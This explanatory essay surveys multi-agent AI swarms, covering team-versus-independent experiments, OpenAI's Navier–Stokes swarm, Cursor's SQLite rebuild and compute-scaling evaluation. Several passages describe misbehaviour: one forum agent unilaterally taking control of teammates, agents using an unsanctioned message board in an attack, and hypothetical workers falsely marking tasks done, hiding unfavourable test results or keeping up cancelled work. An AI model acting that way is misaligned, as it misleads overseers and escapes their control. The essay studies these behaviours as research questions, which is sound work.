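Dividing one agent's budget among five reversed the result. Each agent could then take only about as many actions as the human baseline, and the team cleared no level after the first in LP85 or the third in SB26. One agent with the whole budget got further in both games. Across all the games, independent agents led until each had used about 400,000 output tokens. Reading and writing messages uses tokens from the start but helps only once an agent has found something worth reporting.

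The setup could also have helped the teams apart from the content of the messages. Park and colleagues made the faster members of a team pause until the slowest caught up, which gave them time to think and read before using up more actions. Independent agents never had to pause. The team prompt also tells agents to switch to a different kind of approach after three attempts without improvement and never to stop early, which is also good advice for an agent working alone. Independent agents with the same pauses and advice would make a stricter baseline.

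### Why one agent's progress helps the others

Park and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. A task has m steps, and agent i needs time X_ij to complete step j. Independent agents finish when the fastest one has completed every step by itself. A team that shares each success can move on as soon as any member completes the current step:

T_best = minᵢ Σⱼ X_ij and T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ X_ij.

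Suppose one agent needs 1, 6 and 2 hours for three steps, and another needs 5, 1 and 4 hours for the same steps. Working alone, they finish in 9 and 10 hours. If whichever agent completes a step first shares the result immediately, they both finish in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours.

The advantage can be very large when a task has many steps. Suppose there are ten steps, each taking an agent one hour on average, with the same chance of success in every minute however long the agent has been trying. Within five hours, a single agent finishes about 3% of the time, and at least one of five agents working separately finishes about 15% of the time. A team of five that shares every step finishes more than 99.9% of the time. The model assumes that agents recognize progress with certainty, pass it on without using any time or effort, and then go back to searching independently. Real teams don't meet these assumptions,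 so they fall well short of this result. If they all copy the same idea, five agents may search no more widely than two. If the task has only one step, the two formulas are the same and sharing has no benefit.

A second experiment produced a relay like the one in the model. Sonnet 4.6 agents had three hours to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues ran 20 teams of three and 60 single agents, so both groups had the same total agent-hours. On average over the test cases, the best team's program filled 94.5% of the rectangle and the best single agent's filled 88.3%. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its code was slow and the score barely moved for about half an hour. A teammate read the description, wrote a faster version without looking at the original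 code, and raised the score above 90%. A third agent then extended the rule to count contact with the walls.

Sharing results did not beat independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A single agent solved 52.5%. Two independent agents solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either attempt passed, and two communicating agents solved 60.7%. The two-agent results differ by only one or two tasks, and Park and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. They attribute the result to the official tests running only after the agents stop, so the agents often can't tell which partial results are worth building on.

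The independent agents also had an advantage many users wouldn't have, because the official tests were used to choose between their two attempts. A user without those tests would have to pick one at random, with a 52.5% chance of success, whereas the team's single result passes 60.7% of the time. Communication may therefore still be useful when nobody can check the final answer, although one agent with twice the budget might do just as well.

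### Ten teams of ten

If communication improves a group's results and repeated sampling finds lucky runs, a developer can combine the two methods. Wang and colleagues did this by treating each team as one sample. They divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten, let each team work separately and kept the best result. The agents had no assigned roles. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and could read or post to its team's forum whenever it chose.

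With the small model Qwen3.8-27B, ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The largest gain was on filling gaps in a formal mathematical proof, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best independent agent scored 19.0.

Wang and colleagues explain these results with a model of the mean and the spread. Let μ be the average score of one sample, which can be an agent or a team, and σ the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N samples is

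μ + σ · a_N,

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten draws to 2.51 for 100. On Graph Node Classification, where agents write a program that labels the nodes of a network, 100 agents give these results:

| Use of 100 agents | Mean μ | Spread σ | Expected best | Measured best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
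| 100 independent agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82 | 81.5 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92 | 95.1 |

Sampling adds about 30 points to the average independent agent's score and only 13 to the average team's, but the average team starts 27 points higher, so teams still come out ahead. A single team of 100 is only one sample, so it would gain nothing from sampling, and any advantage would have to come from its mean score.

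The budgets were equal in agent-hours, but team members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as independent agents, depending on the task. The extra tokens don't seem to explain the result for Graph Node Classification, because even for 200 independent agents (a_N = 2.75), the expected best score by the model is 84.5, still well below the teams' score.

The model predicts which method wins on 9 of the 12 tasks. It does badly when scores are far from normally distributed, for instance when many runs fail or score just below a ceiling. The effect of team size is also hard to estimate from so few runs. On Graph Node Classification, twenty teams of five scored 77.6, below the independent agents, while two teams of 50 both scored 100. When Wang and colleagues enlarged a single team from 64 to 100 agents, its score fell on all four tasks they tried. At that size, the forum's index no longer showed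 agents all the older posts, so much larger swarms with better tools may not have the same drop.

Comparing one team of ten with the best of ten independent agents shows what communication itself adds. The team did better on 8 of the 12 tasks, including Graph Node Classification, where it averaged 79.0 against 69.1. Teams of two showed no such benefit on that task, averaging 57.4 after six hours against 57.6 for the better of two independent agents.

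Teams also helped less with a stronger model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sampling teams did better than sampling single agents on three of eight tasks, about the same on three and slightly worse on two. Ke and colleagues saw the same pattern on their word problems, where a team helped little once one agent could solve the task reliably.

Adding a manager removed the benefit. The managed teams that did worse than independent agents used the same model and tasks as these teams. On Borden Source Inversion, where agents infer the source of groundwater contamination from well measurements, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, the average team without a manager scored 76.5, and the best of ten independent agents scored 79.9. However, Wang and colleagues removed the forum when they added the manager, so the experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from the manager's decisions or from the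 workers' inability to talk to each other.

In November 2026, Google brought a related design to Antigravity, its platform for software development with agents. According to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet*, the platform's `/swarm` command turns one prompt into a coordinated team that the user can watch in real time. Google's documentation page, *Swarm (/swarm)*, describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work.

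Unlike the agents in the two studies, Antigravity's agents can have assigned roles. In Google's interview *How agents are reshaping software engineering*, Varun Mohan, the head of Antigravity, explains that users can put Gemini 4 Carbon in charge of architecture and verification while faster models make routine edits. The agents work in separate workspaces so that their edits don't conflict. A lead model could become a bottleneck, as Wang and colleagues' manager did, but the other agents can share findings on the message board without going through the lead model.

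### Communication without more agency

A coordination effect shows that fan-out is more than best-of-n, since independent runs can't use one another's discoveries, but it doesn't show that the team is more of an agent. Tree search also passes information between branches, because the score of one branch affects whether the program continues another. In tree search, as in Park and colleagues' model of a team, the gain comes from starting each step from the best result so far. Park and colleagues compare their teams to sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that scores many partial solutions, drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones.

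A useful baseline would therefore be a program that periodically copies the best solution to every worker. If it did as well as a team with a forum, letting agents choose what to post and adopt would add nothing. Neither study includes this comparison.

There is some reason to think the program would do worse. In the packing task, the best idea came from an agent whose own version had barely improved the score, so a search that keeps only high scores might have dropped it. A design that was behind the team's best also proved useful when four GPT-5.6 Sol agents tried to write the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. One agent had a design of 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970. It combined its design with part of a teammate's and reached 1,959, which the teammate then trimmed to 1,957. When four agents worked independently, their smallest program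 was 3,160 bytes. The agents on the team could explain ideas and combine parts of different solutions, which simple tree search can't do. This makes their messages more informative, but they still used them only to improve a solution to the task they were given.

Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, show how far an account without agency can go. They describe teamwork as an optimization problem in which each agent controls one part of a shared solution. In their main experiment, the shared solution is a set of routes for robots, and each agent plans the routes of three. When agent b considers replacing its current routes x_b with new routes u, it tries to make this quantity as low as possible:

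L_b(u) − L_b(x_b) + R_b(u; x).

L_b is the cost for an agent's own robots, x is the whole team's current plan, and R_b is an estimate of how the change would affect everyone else. A shortcut that saves the agent's own robots 5 units but causes a collision costing 20 scores −5 + 20 = +15, so the agent should look for another route. After each round, a program checks the proposals against the shared plan and merges those that don't interfere.

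Ilin and Richtárik prove that, under certain assumptions, the gap between the current plan and the best one shrinks by a constant proportion each round until it reaches a floor set by errors in R_b. The proof doesn't cover cases where two agents must change their parts at the same time for either change to help. In the experiments, a team of three found collision-free routes in every run, and its plans were better than those of one agent that controlled all the robots. Without the information in R_b, the team rarely avoided collisions. The agents needed to communicate, but fixed rules determined who worked on what, what information each agent received and which proposals were accepted.

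A group can also organize itself without any agent directing the others. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained three agents to gather wood, mine and craft tools in Minecraft. Before each turn, every agent bids, and the highest bidder acts. With learned bids, the group earned an average reward of 41.5, compared with 25.4 for the best of three other ways to allocate turns among the same agents. The agents choose part of the group's structure, since their bids rather than a developer set the order of turns, but each agent controls only its own bid and actions.

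A few cases in Wang and colleagues' forums look more like agency. They searched the posts from 707 team runs and found five runs in which one agent gave most of the instructions throughout. They studied one of these closely, in which a team of five agents worked on the groundwater task. Soon after a teammate's breakthrough, one agent started to divide the search, assign steps by name and declare some directions closed to everyone. It later told a teammate to stop submitting along the main line of search and wait. The teammate agreed and submitted less than half as often for about fifty minutes.

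No person or program had put that agent in charge, and its instructions became goals that other runs pursued. This is much closer to a persistent subgoal and a self-chosen structure than copying a good solution is. It still happened on a forum that the researchers had provided, whereas agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face used an unsanctioned message board. The team finished fourth among the ten five-agent teams on that task, so the arrangement brought no obvious benefit, and a benchmark score would not have revealed that one agent had taken control of the others.

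## Ten thousand agents on one mathematics problem

The largest teams in these studies had 100 agents. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in less than four days. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one. OpenAI ran no smaller swarm for comparison, so the result doesn't show that a large swarm can do what a small one can't. One of OpenAI's own researchers gives the swarm little of the credit.

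### A swarm that people steered

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can form a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI says its agents proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This settles two of the four versions in the official statement of the problem, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) points out that most people mean the versions without such a force when they refer to the problem.

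According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and on 1 September it set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours.

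OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. When a further-trained version of the model became available, OpenAI switched the agents to it. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. A group that had received this guidance found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

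The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. The 10,000 agents averaged about 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or about one message every 20 minutes. A single agent writing at the same speed would need about a century to produce as many tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

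The swarm had little opportunity to act on the outside world for its size. People chose the problems, moved agents between them and decided when to pool ideas, and the agents worked with a stored copy of the internet. The run used an enormous amount of computation, but its published description mentions no independent action that affected anything beyond the task.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

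OpenAI published the proof as a 166-page paper and as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Institute said the problem "has apparently been settled", but that it would evaluate the result without hurry.

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two versions don't match. One lemma in the original paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker result by a slightly different argument. The Lean check therefore supports the final theorem but not every step in the original paper.

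They also showed how easily such a mismatch can hide a mistake. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it even though the original proof was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the paper. The theorem is therefore probably true, but the written argument still lacks independent confirmation.

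In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a separate result, with help from AI, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Lean checks only that code proves the statement at the top of the file, so people still have to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. When Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* covered the claim, nobody outside the team had reported confirming this, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

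### What one run can show

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, gave most of the credit to the new model rather than the swarm. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, as Understanding AI reports. He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because runs of that size are expensive.

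If the proof holds, the run shows that this model can find it with this many agents and this much guidance. It doesn't show how many agents the problem needed or whether their messages helped. The better model, the Euler solution and the pooled ideas all arrived during the run, and any of them could explain the success. OpenAI also started on every open prize problem and then concentrated on the most promising one, so the result doesn't indicate how often a swarm of this size would solve a problem chosen in advance.

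Smaller teams have also produced new mathematics. The Euler effort took about 5,000 agent-hours, whereas 10,000 agents running for 88 hours would use 880,000. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis places them, up from a previous record of about 42%. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Claude coordinated about sixty subagents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics, less than 1/4,000 of the Navier–Stokes total. These problems may have been much easier, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a new result doesn't always require thousands of agents.

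A proper test would give the same version of the model the same starting material and vary only the number of agents. Another group of 10,000 would work without messaging each other, to measure the effect of coordination. Each repeat of the Navier–Stokes run would cost millions of dollars, but the Euler problem would be far cheaper. OpenAI could run it several times with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, as long as none of them could read the published solution.

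Even with such data, Brown's percentage would depend on how much time the comparison allows. Suppose the swarm had a 60% chance of finding the proof in four days, while a single agent with the same model had a 1% chance in four days and a 55% chance with unlimited time. Suppose also that an older model had no chance with any number of agents. With a four-day limit, removing either the new model or the swarm would cut the chance to almost zero, so it would be odd to give the model 90% of the credit. With unlimited time, the swarm adds only 5 of the 60 percentage points, which is consistent with Brown's percentage.

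Understanding AI suggests he may have meant something like this, with the swarm mainly reaching the result sooner. The century of writing doesn't rule that out. Thousands of agents working at once are bound to repeat some of one another's work, so a single agent might need far fewer tokens.

### Stepping on toes

Economists call this kind of waste "stepping on toes", because people working on the same project duplicate work and get in each other's way. Toby Ord's λ measures how well a team avoids it. If one agent needs time T₁, then N agents need

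T_N = T₁ / N^λ,

and together they use N × T_N = N^(1−λ) × T₁ agent-hours. At λ = 1 the work divides perfectly and costs nothing extra. At λ = 0 more agents don't help at all.

At λ = 0.6, the middle of Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a hundred agents finish about 16 times as fast as one, since 100^0.6 ≈ 16. They use about 6 times as many agent-hours (100/16). A task that takes one agent 160 hours would take the group about 10 hours, or roughly 1,000 agent-hours in total.

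| Agents | Speedup, λ = 0.5 | Speedup, λ = 0.6 | Speedup, λ = 0.7 | Agent-hours compared with one agent, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 63 | 126 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 | 40 |

In principle, one can calculate λ from the finishing times of two teams of different sizes. If one agent takes 40 hours and ten agents take 10 hours, the speedup is 4, and λ = log 4 / log 10 ≈ 0.6. But a value measured on small teams may not hold for large ones, and it will differ between tasks. A proof with many separate cases should be easier to divide among agents than one in which each lemma depends on the last.

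As a rough estimate from the formula with λ = 0.6, 1,000 agents would have needed four times as long on Navier–Stokes, about 350 hours or 15 days, but less than half as many agent-hours. This fits Brown's guess that the smaller swarm might have done nearly as well. However, Ord's estimate is for a different model, and the formula assumes that a team of any size eventually succeeds.

Unlike OpenAI's run, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 compared teams of different sizes. Understanding AI, citing the model's system card, reports that performance rose most between one agent and 10, and much less beyond that. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Ord's formula predicts the same pattern. At λ = 0.6, 10 agents would need about 8 hours, and 30 agents about 4 hours, to do what 100 agents do in 2 hours. The 10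 agents would use 80 agent-hours, compared with 200 for the 100 agents.

The benefit of using a team rather than a single agent may be growing. On BrowseComp, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for a multi-agent system, so the team removed about 17% of the failures. A table from R&D World (2026) lists 84.3% and 88.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a 27% reduction in failures, and 88.0% and 93.3% for Claude Mythos 5, a 44% reduction. By contrast, stronger models gained less from teams in the experiments of Ke and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. The table doesn't give token budgets, so the newer teams may simply have used more computation.

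### When speed counts as ability

OpenAI promises in its guide to GPT-5.6 that dividing suitable work among agents brings both faster completion and "higher intelligence". A test with a time limit can't separate the two. Suppose one agent needs 1,000 hours to solve a problem and a team of 100 agents needs 63. With a limit of 100 hours, only the team solves it, so the team looks more able. But the team is only faster, because the single agent would also solve the problem if the limit were 1,000 hours.

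Anthropic extended the limit, which is the obvious way to tell the two explanations apart. If the smaller group catches up, the larger group's advantage was speed. If the smaller group levels off at a lower score, the larger group can do something the smaller one can't, at least with the tools and memory the smaller one has.

An agent's context limits how long it can usefully work. Split evenly, the Navier–Stokes tokens came to 13 million per agent, about twelve times the context of GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless the internal model's context is much larger, its agents must have repeatedly discarded or summarized earlier work. A single agent working for years would have to do so thousands of times, and each summary could lose something it later needed. More time might then bring little progress, even if the model could do every step.

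Better memory closed most of that gap for Kimi K2.5 on BrowseComp, and it might have done the same for the single agent that Park and colleagues gave a whole team's actions. A fair test of a long single run therefore needs good memory as well as extra time.

The distinction between speed and ability may not matter to someone with a fixed deadline. A security flaw that a swarm can find before the next software update poses a different problem from one that a single agent would find next year. In AI research, speed can also lead to ability indirectly. Running experiments faster doesn't make the swarm itself more capable, but the results could improve the next model.

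Brown thinks a threefold speedup of AI research is possible, but he doesn't expect a hundredfold one any time soon. At λ = 0.6, a threefold speedup would require about six times as many agents, and a hundredfold one about 2,200 times as many. Experiments also take time to run, no matter how many agents there are. If they take up a third of a project's time and can't be shortened, adding agents can't make the project more than three times as fast.

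### Scores as curves

A single benchmark score doesn't show these differences because it usually describes one arrangement at one budget. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Brown proposed measuring models by curves of performance against compute. He also argued that preparedness frameworks, the rules AI companies use to decide which capabilities require stronger safeguards, should account for realistic high-compute use.

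Suppose model A scores 40% with one dollar per task and 45% with a hundred dollars, while model B scores 35% and 60%. A test at one dollar would rank A first and would not show that B improves much more with a larger budget. This mattered less with older models. *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, Web Directions' recorded conversation with Brown, points out that there was no way to scale up test-time compute for GPT-3, even with $10 million to spend.

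Testing only single agents can therefore understate what a model can do. If one agent completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a hundred independent attempts would include at least one success 87% of the time, though an evaluator might reasonably call the risk low based on the single-agent rate. The higher rate matters if the attacker can recognize a success and failed attempts don't raise an alarm. A team that shares results could do better still, as Park and colleagues' teams did on ARC-AGI-3. A useful curve would show the best arrangement found at each budget, whether one long run, many independent runs or a team.

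The result also depends on whether groups are compared at equal hours or equal agent-hours. In Anthropic's two-hour test, 100 agents beat 10. If the 10 agents had worked for twenty hours, matching the larger group's agent-hours, they might well have won. The comparison at equal hours is more useful to a company with a deadline, and the one at equal agent-hours to a company with a fixed budget. A safety evaluator needs both, because some attackers have little time and others have little money.

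Evaluators can't spend millions of dollars on every test, so they would have to extrapolate the most expensive part of the curve from cheaper runs. Gains that look steady with up to ten agents might fade at a hundred. Cheaper runs might also fail at a task that becomes possible only when agents have time to build on one another's results. Evaluators could reduce the risk of a wrong extrapolation by running a few tests at much larger budgets and comparing the results with the prediction.

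## Coding swarms with planners and workers

A large software project involves more reading and writing than fits in one context, so agents must leave unfinished work in a form other agents can continue. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, designed its swarm around this handover, so the swarm is a good case for studying persistent subgoals, which are intermediate aims that remain after the run in which they were set.

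### A tree of tasks

Fortune (2026) described an earlier Cursor project in which hundreds of agents worked on a web browser. Planners wrote tasks and workers carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was complete, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The browser fell far short of polished software, according to *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), Cursor's own account of the system that replaced this one in July.

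The new system has two main roles, planners and workers. A planner splits a goal into pieces and delegates them rather than writing code itself. Some pieces go to other planners, which split them again. This produces a tree with the whole project at the root and, at the leaves, tasks small enough for one worker. For a database, the root might divide into reading queries, storing data and computing results, each of which would divide further. The developer doesn't fix the shape of the tree in advance. Cursor generally uses an expensive model for the planners and a cheaper one for the workers, which do no planning.

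Lin argues that the tree mainly solves a memory problem. A single agent has to keep the overall goal, its position in the project and the details of the current piece in one context, and over a long job it tends to lose either the overview or the details. In the swarm, no run needs both. Lin suspects that this separation matters more than working in parallel, which fits the weak reading of Anthropic's claim about tokens. Cursor could test the idea by running the same tree one task at a time. If Lin is right, the software should be about as good but take longer to build. The idea is plausible, because the recursive models that Zhang and colleagues studied made their calls one after another and still gained from short contexts.

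Agents pass information between runs through two kinds of shared document. The first kind records design decisions. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to the document, and the compiler checks that reference. The second is a "field guide", a folder of lessons that the agents maintain themselves under a fixed length limit. Every new agent starts with a copy. The models' weights don't change during a project, so without the guide, a lesson from one run would be lost along with that run's context.

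Cursor added the design documents because planners had been interfering with each other's work. Two planners that don't know about each other may build the same thing in different ways, which Cursor calls split-brain design. Planners that did know about each other caused even more trouble by blocking each other with competing edits, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The browser swarm had used a dedicated integrator to resolve conflicts, but The Decoder reports that this agent created more bottlenecks than it removed, much like the manager in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In the new system, a neutral agent intervenes only when two changes conflict.

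### Rebuilding SQLite

Cursor tested the old and new swarms by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents got the 835-page manual but not the source code, the test suites, the finished program or internet access. Cursor scored the results with sqllogictest, a collection of millions of database queries with known answers, which the agents didn't know existed. The models may still have learned parts of SQLite's code in training, since the code is public and widely copied.

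The Decoder describes four configurations. In two of them, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5 filled every role. In the other two, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 planned and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheaper model, did the work. After four hours, the new swarm had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, while the old swarm, using the same models, had passed between 11% and 77%. Every configuration of the new swarm later reached 100%.

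Cursor's cost chart adds two configurations in which Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 filled every role, with comparable results.

| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

The workers in the GPT-5.5 run cost $9,373, about 23 times the $411 for the Composer workers under Opus. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in total, compared with 2.6 billion for the Opus run. If workers had a similar share of the tokens in both runs, the GPT-5.5 workers used nearly six times as many tokens at about four times the price per token. The extra tokens would then have contributed at least as much to the cost difference as the higher price, although The Decoder attributes the difference almost entirely to price.

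The old swarm's run with Grok 4.5 shows that more activity doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The swarm made 68,000 commits (saved changes to the code) in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new swarm. It also had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, compared with fewer than 1,000 for the new swarm. In one file, 1,173 agents ran into 7,771 conflicts. The old swarm divided the project into 54 packages, three of which separately handled SQL, the language of database queries, while the new swarm settled early on nine.

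With Opus as planner, the old swarm scored 97% with 19,013 lines of code, and the new one scored 100% with 4,645. The shorter program is probably easier to maintain, but checking its answers to queries does little to measure its speed or whether it recovers from a crash.

Cursor compared two swarms and never had a single agent do the whole job, so the experiment can't show whether a swarm was necessary. Cursor also changed several things at once, including the shared documents, the handling of conflicts and the version control system, which it rebuilt from scratch. Any of these changes could account for most of the improvement.

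Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells fleets of agents as part of its editor and the cheapest configuration used Cursor's own model for the workers. SpaceX, which bought Cursor's parent company, also makes Grok. Cursor has published the code from the run in which Opus filled every role, so outsiders can check that program's test score but not what it cost to produce.

### Where a team's money goes

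*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) directly compares teams with single agents on ProgramBench, a set of 200 programs that an agent has to rebuild. The agent gets the documentation and a finished copy of the program, which it can run but not take apart. Hidden tests then check whether the new program behaves like the original.

In each team, a lead agent delegates subtasks to workers. It can start a new worker or resume an existing one. A resumed worker keeps its whole conversation history, with the new assignment added at the end.

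Samway and colleagues treat the design of a team as a budget problem. A configuration *c* consists of the stage of work at which the lead delegates, the workers' model, the number of workers and the lead's model. The ideal configuration for a budget *B* would achieve

R*(B) = max R(c), subject to C(c) ≤ B,

where R is the average score and C the total cost. Trying every configuration would be far too expensive, so they varied one choice at a time and measured the gain per extra dollar over a single agent:

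η = (R_team − R_solo) / (C_team − C_solo).

The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over three runs, with scores out of 100. In the last row, the workers use Luna, a much cheaper model from the same family.

| Arrangement | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, minimal instructions | 52.1 | $0.24 |
| One agent, told to plan, build and verify | 57.7 | $0.38 |
| Team, minimal instructions, lead keeps working | 55.9 | $0.91 |
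| Team, minimal instructions, lead waits | 61.8 | $1.28 |
| Team, workers at every stage, lead waits | 63.1 | $2.29 |
| Team, workers only for planning, lead waits | 63.4 | $1.12 |
| The same, with Luna workers | 60.1 | $0.40 |

Teams beat single agents given the same instructions, but most teams cost three to seven times as much. Teams that used workers only for planning scored as well as teams that used them at every stage, and cost half as much. Over all 200 tasks, the planning-only teams gained 5.7 points for an extra $148, or 3.8 points per $100.

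Better instructions raised the score more cheaply than any team of Sol agents did. Telling one agent to plan, build and verify added 5.6 points for about $28 over the 200 tasks, or 20 points per $100. With those instructions, the single agent also outscored the minimally instructed team whose lead kept working, and it cost less than half as much.

Samway and colleagues didn't match budgets, and they kept every GPT-5.6 model at medium reasoning effort. A single Sol agent at a higher setting might have closed some of the gap. The last row comes closest to a matched budget. There, a team with Luna workers beat the single agent by 2.4 points and cost two cents more per task, which suggests that delegation has a real but small benefit.

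Cursor's planners divide the project, whereas Samway and colleagues' planning workers run the original program and report its behavior to the lead, which draws up the plan and writes the code. Each worker ran the program about seven times, for a total of 109 runs by a team of sixteen and 15 by a team of two. The reports gave the lead facts that it couldn't have worked out from the documentation, as web searches did for Anthropic's research agents. Scores kept rising up to sixteen planning workers, but coding workers beyond the fourth only divided the same plan into smaller pieces.

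The two projects' results with cheap workers seem to conflict. Cursor's cheap workers wrote a complete database, but when Luna workers wrote code, the team scored slightly below a single Sol agent. Part of the explanation is that Composer 2.5 is cheap but capable. The Decoder reports that its benchmark results are on par with those of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while Luna alone scored only 37.4 on ProgramBench with full instructions. SQLite also came with a long manual, so Cursor's planners could settle most questions before a worker started.

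### What outlasts a run

A model reasoning alone also sets intermediate aims. It may write that it first needs to understand a file format, and this guides what it writes next. When the context ends, or the software removes the part containing the aim, the aim is lost unless the model has saved it somewhere. Cursor's swarm routinely saves such aims. A planner writes a subtask, a worker created afterward carries it out, and a later worker may have to respect a decision made along the way.

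A project's aims can persist across sessions without delegation. In Claude Code, as The Decoder describes, an initializing agent can set up a progress file and a first commit, and later sessions read the file, do some work and update it. Single agents can work on such a project one after another, and its aims persist because of the file. Running several agents at once only increases the number that can act on the file.

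Samway and colleagues' experiments are a rough test of whether it helps for workers to keep their history between assignments. When leads delegated at every stage, 38% to 48% of their assignments went to workers with earlier history. When leads delegated only planning, almost none did, and the teams scored just as well. When the limit on workers was raised from five to twenty, leads started new workers instead of resuming old ones, and scores hardly changed. A worker's accumulated history therefore seems to have added little. But these tasks took ten minutes or less on average, and starting over each time could do much more harm on a project that lasts for days.

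A swarm's written subtasks are more simply described as items on a to-do list than as the swarm's goals. The list can hold an item without wanting it done, just as an office calendar keeps appointments after the person who made them has left the company. An item has no effect until a program passes it to a model, which then treats it like a request from a user. Even an orchestrator that was rewarded in training for delegating hands out its subgoals as text.

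But the comparison with a calendar is too dismissive, because the runs that read the list can act on it with considerable skill. Their behavior matters most when following the written instruction becomes difficult or pointless. A system that pursues a goal will then change its methods to reach the same result, while one that works through a list will do the items it can as written and leave the rest undone. Three tests could help distinguish them.

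### Obstacles, cancellations and conflicts

Researchers could block a subtask partway through and see whether the system finds another route. Suppose a worker is told to speed up queries using a certain library, but the library is missing. The worker could write the code it needs itself, ask for help, report failure or falsely mark the task as done. The test would be more informative if the worker then stopped and a new run started with only its notes. The system would show persistence in the stronger sense if the new run tried a different method to reach the same result.

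The researchers could also cancel the parent task and see whether the agent keeps working on the subtask. If a user drops a feature from the database, work on its parts no longer has a purpose. An agent might continue only because its instructions still list the subtask, so the researchers would have to make sure it had read the cancellation. If it still continued, or moved the work under another heading, the subtask would look much more like a goal in its own right.

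In the third test, a subtask conflicts with the project as a whole. Suppose one worker has built a storage format, and the planner decides to replace it because it slows everything else down. A worker with no attachment to its subtask would help remove the format. An attached worker might restore the deleted files, hide test results that favor the replacement, or argue against the change without new evidence. Honest disagreement wouldn't count as attachment, since the worker may know something the planner doesn't.

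Samway and colleagues ran none of these tests, and Cursor's SQLite experiment compared code quality and cost. Both projects still produced some relevant observations, mostly by accident.

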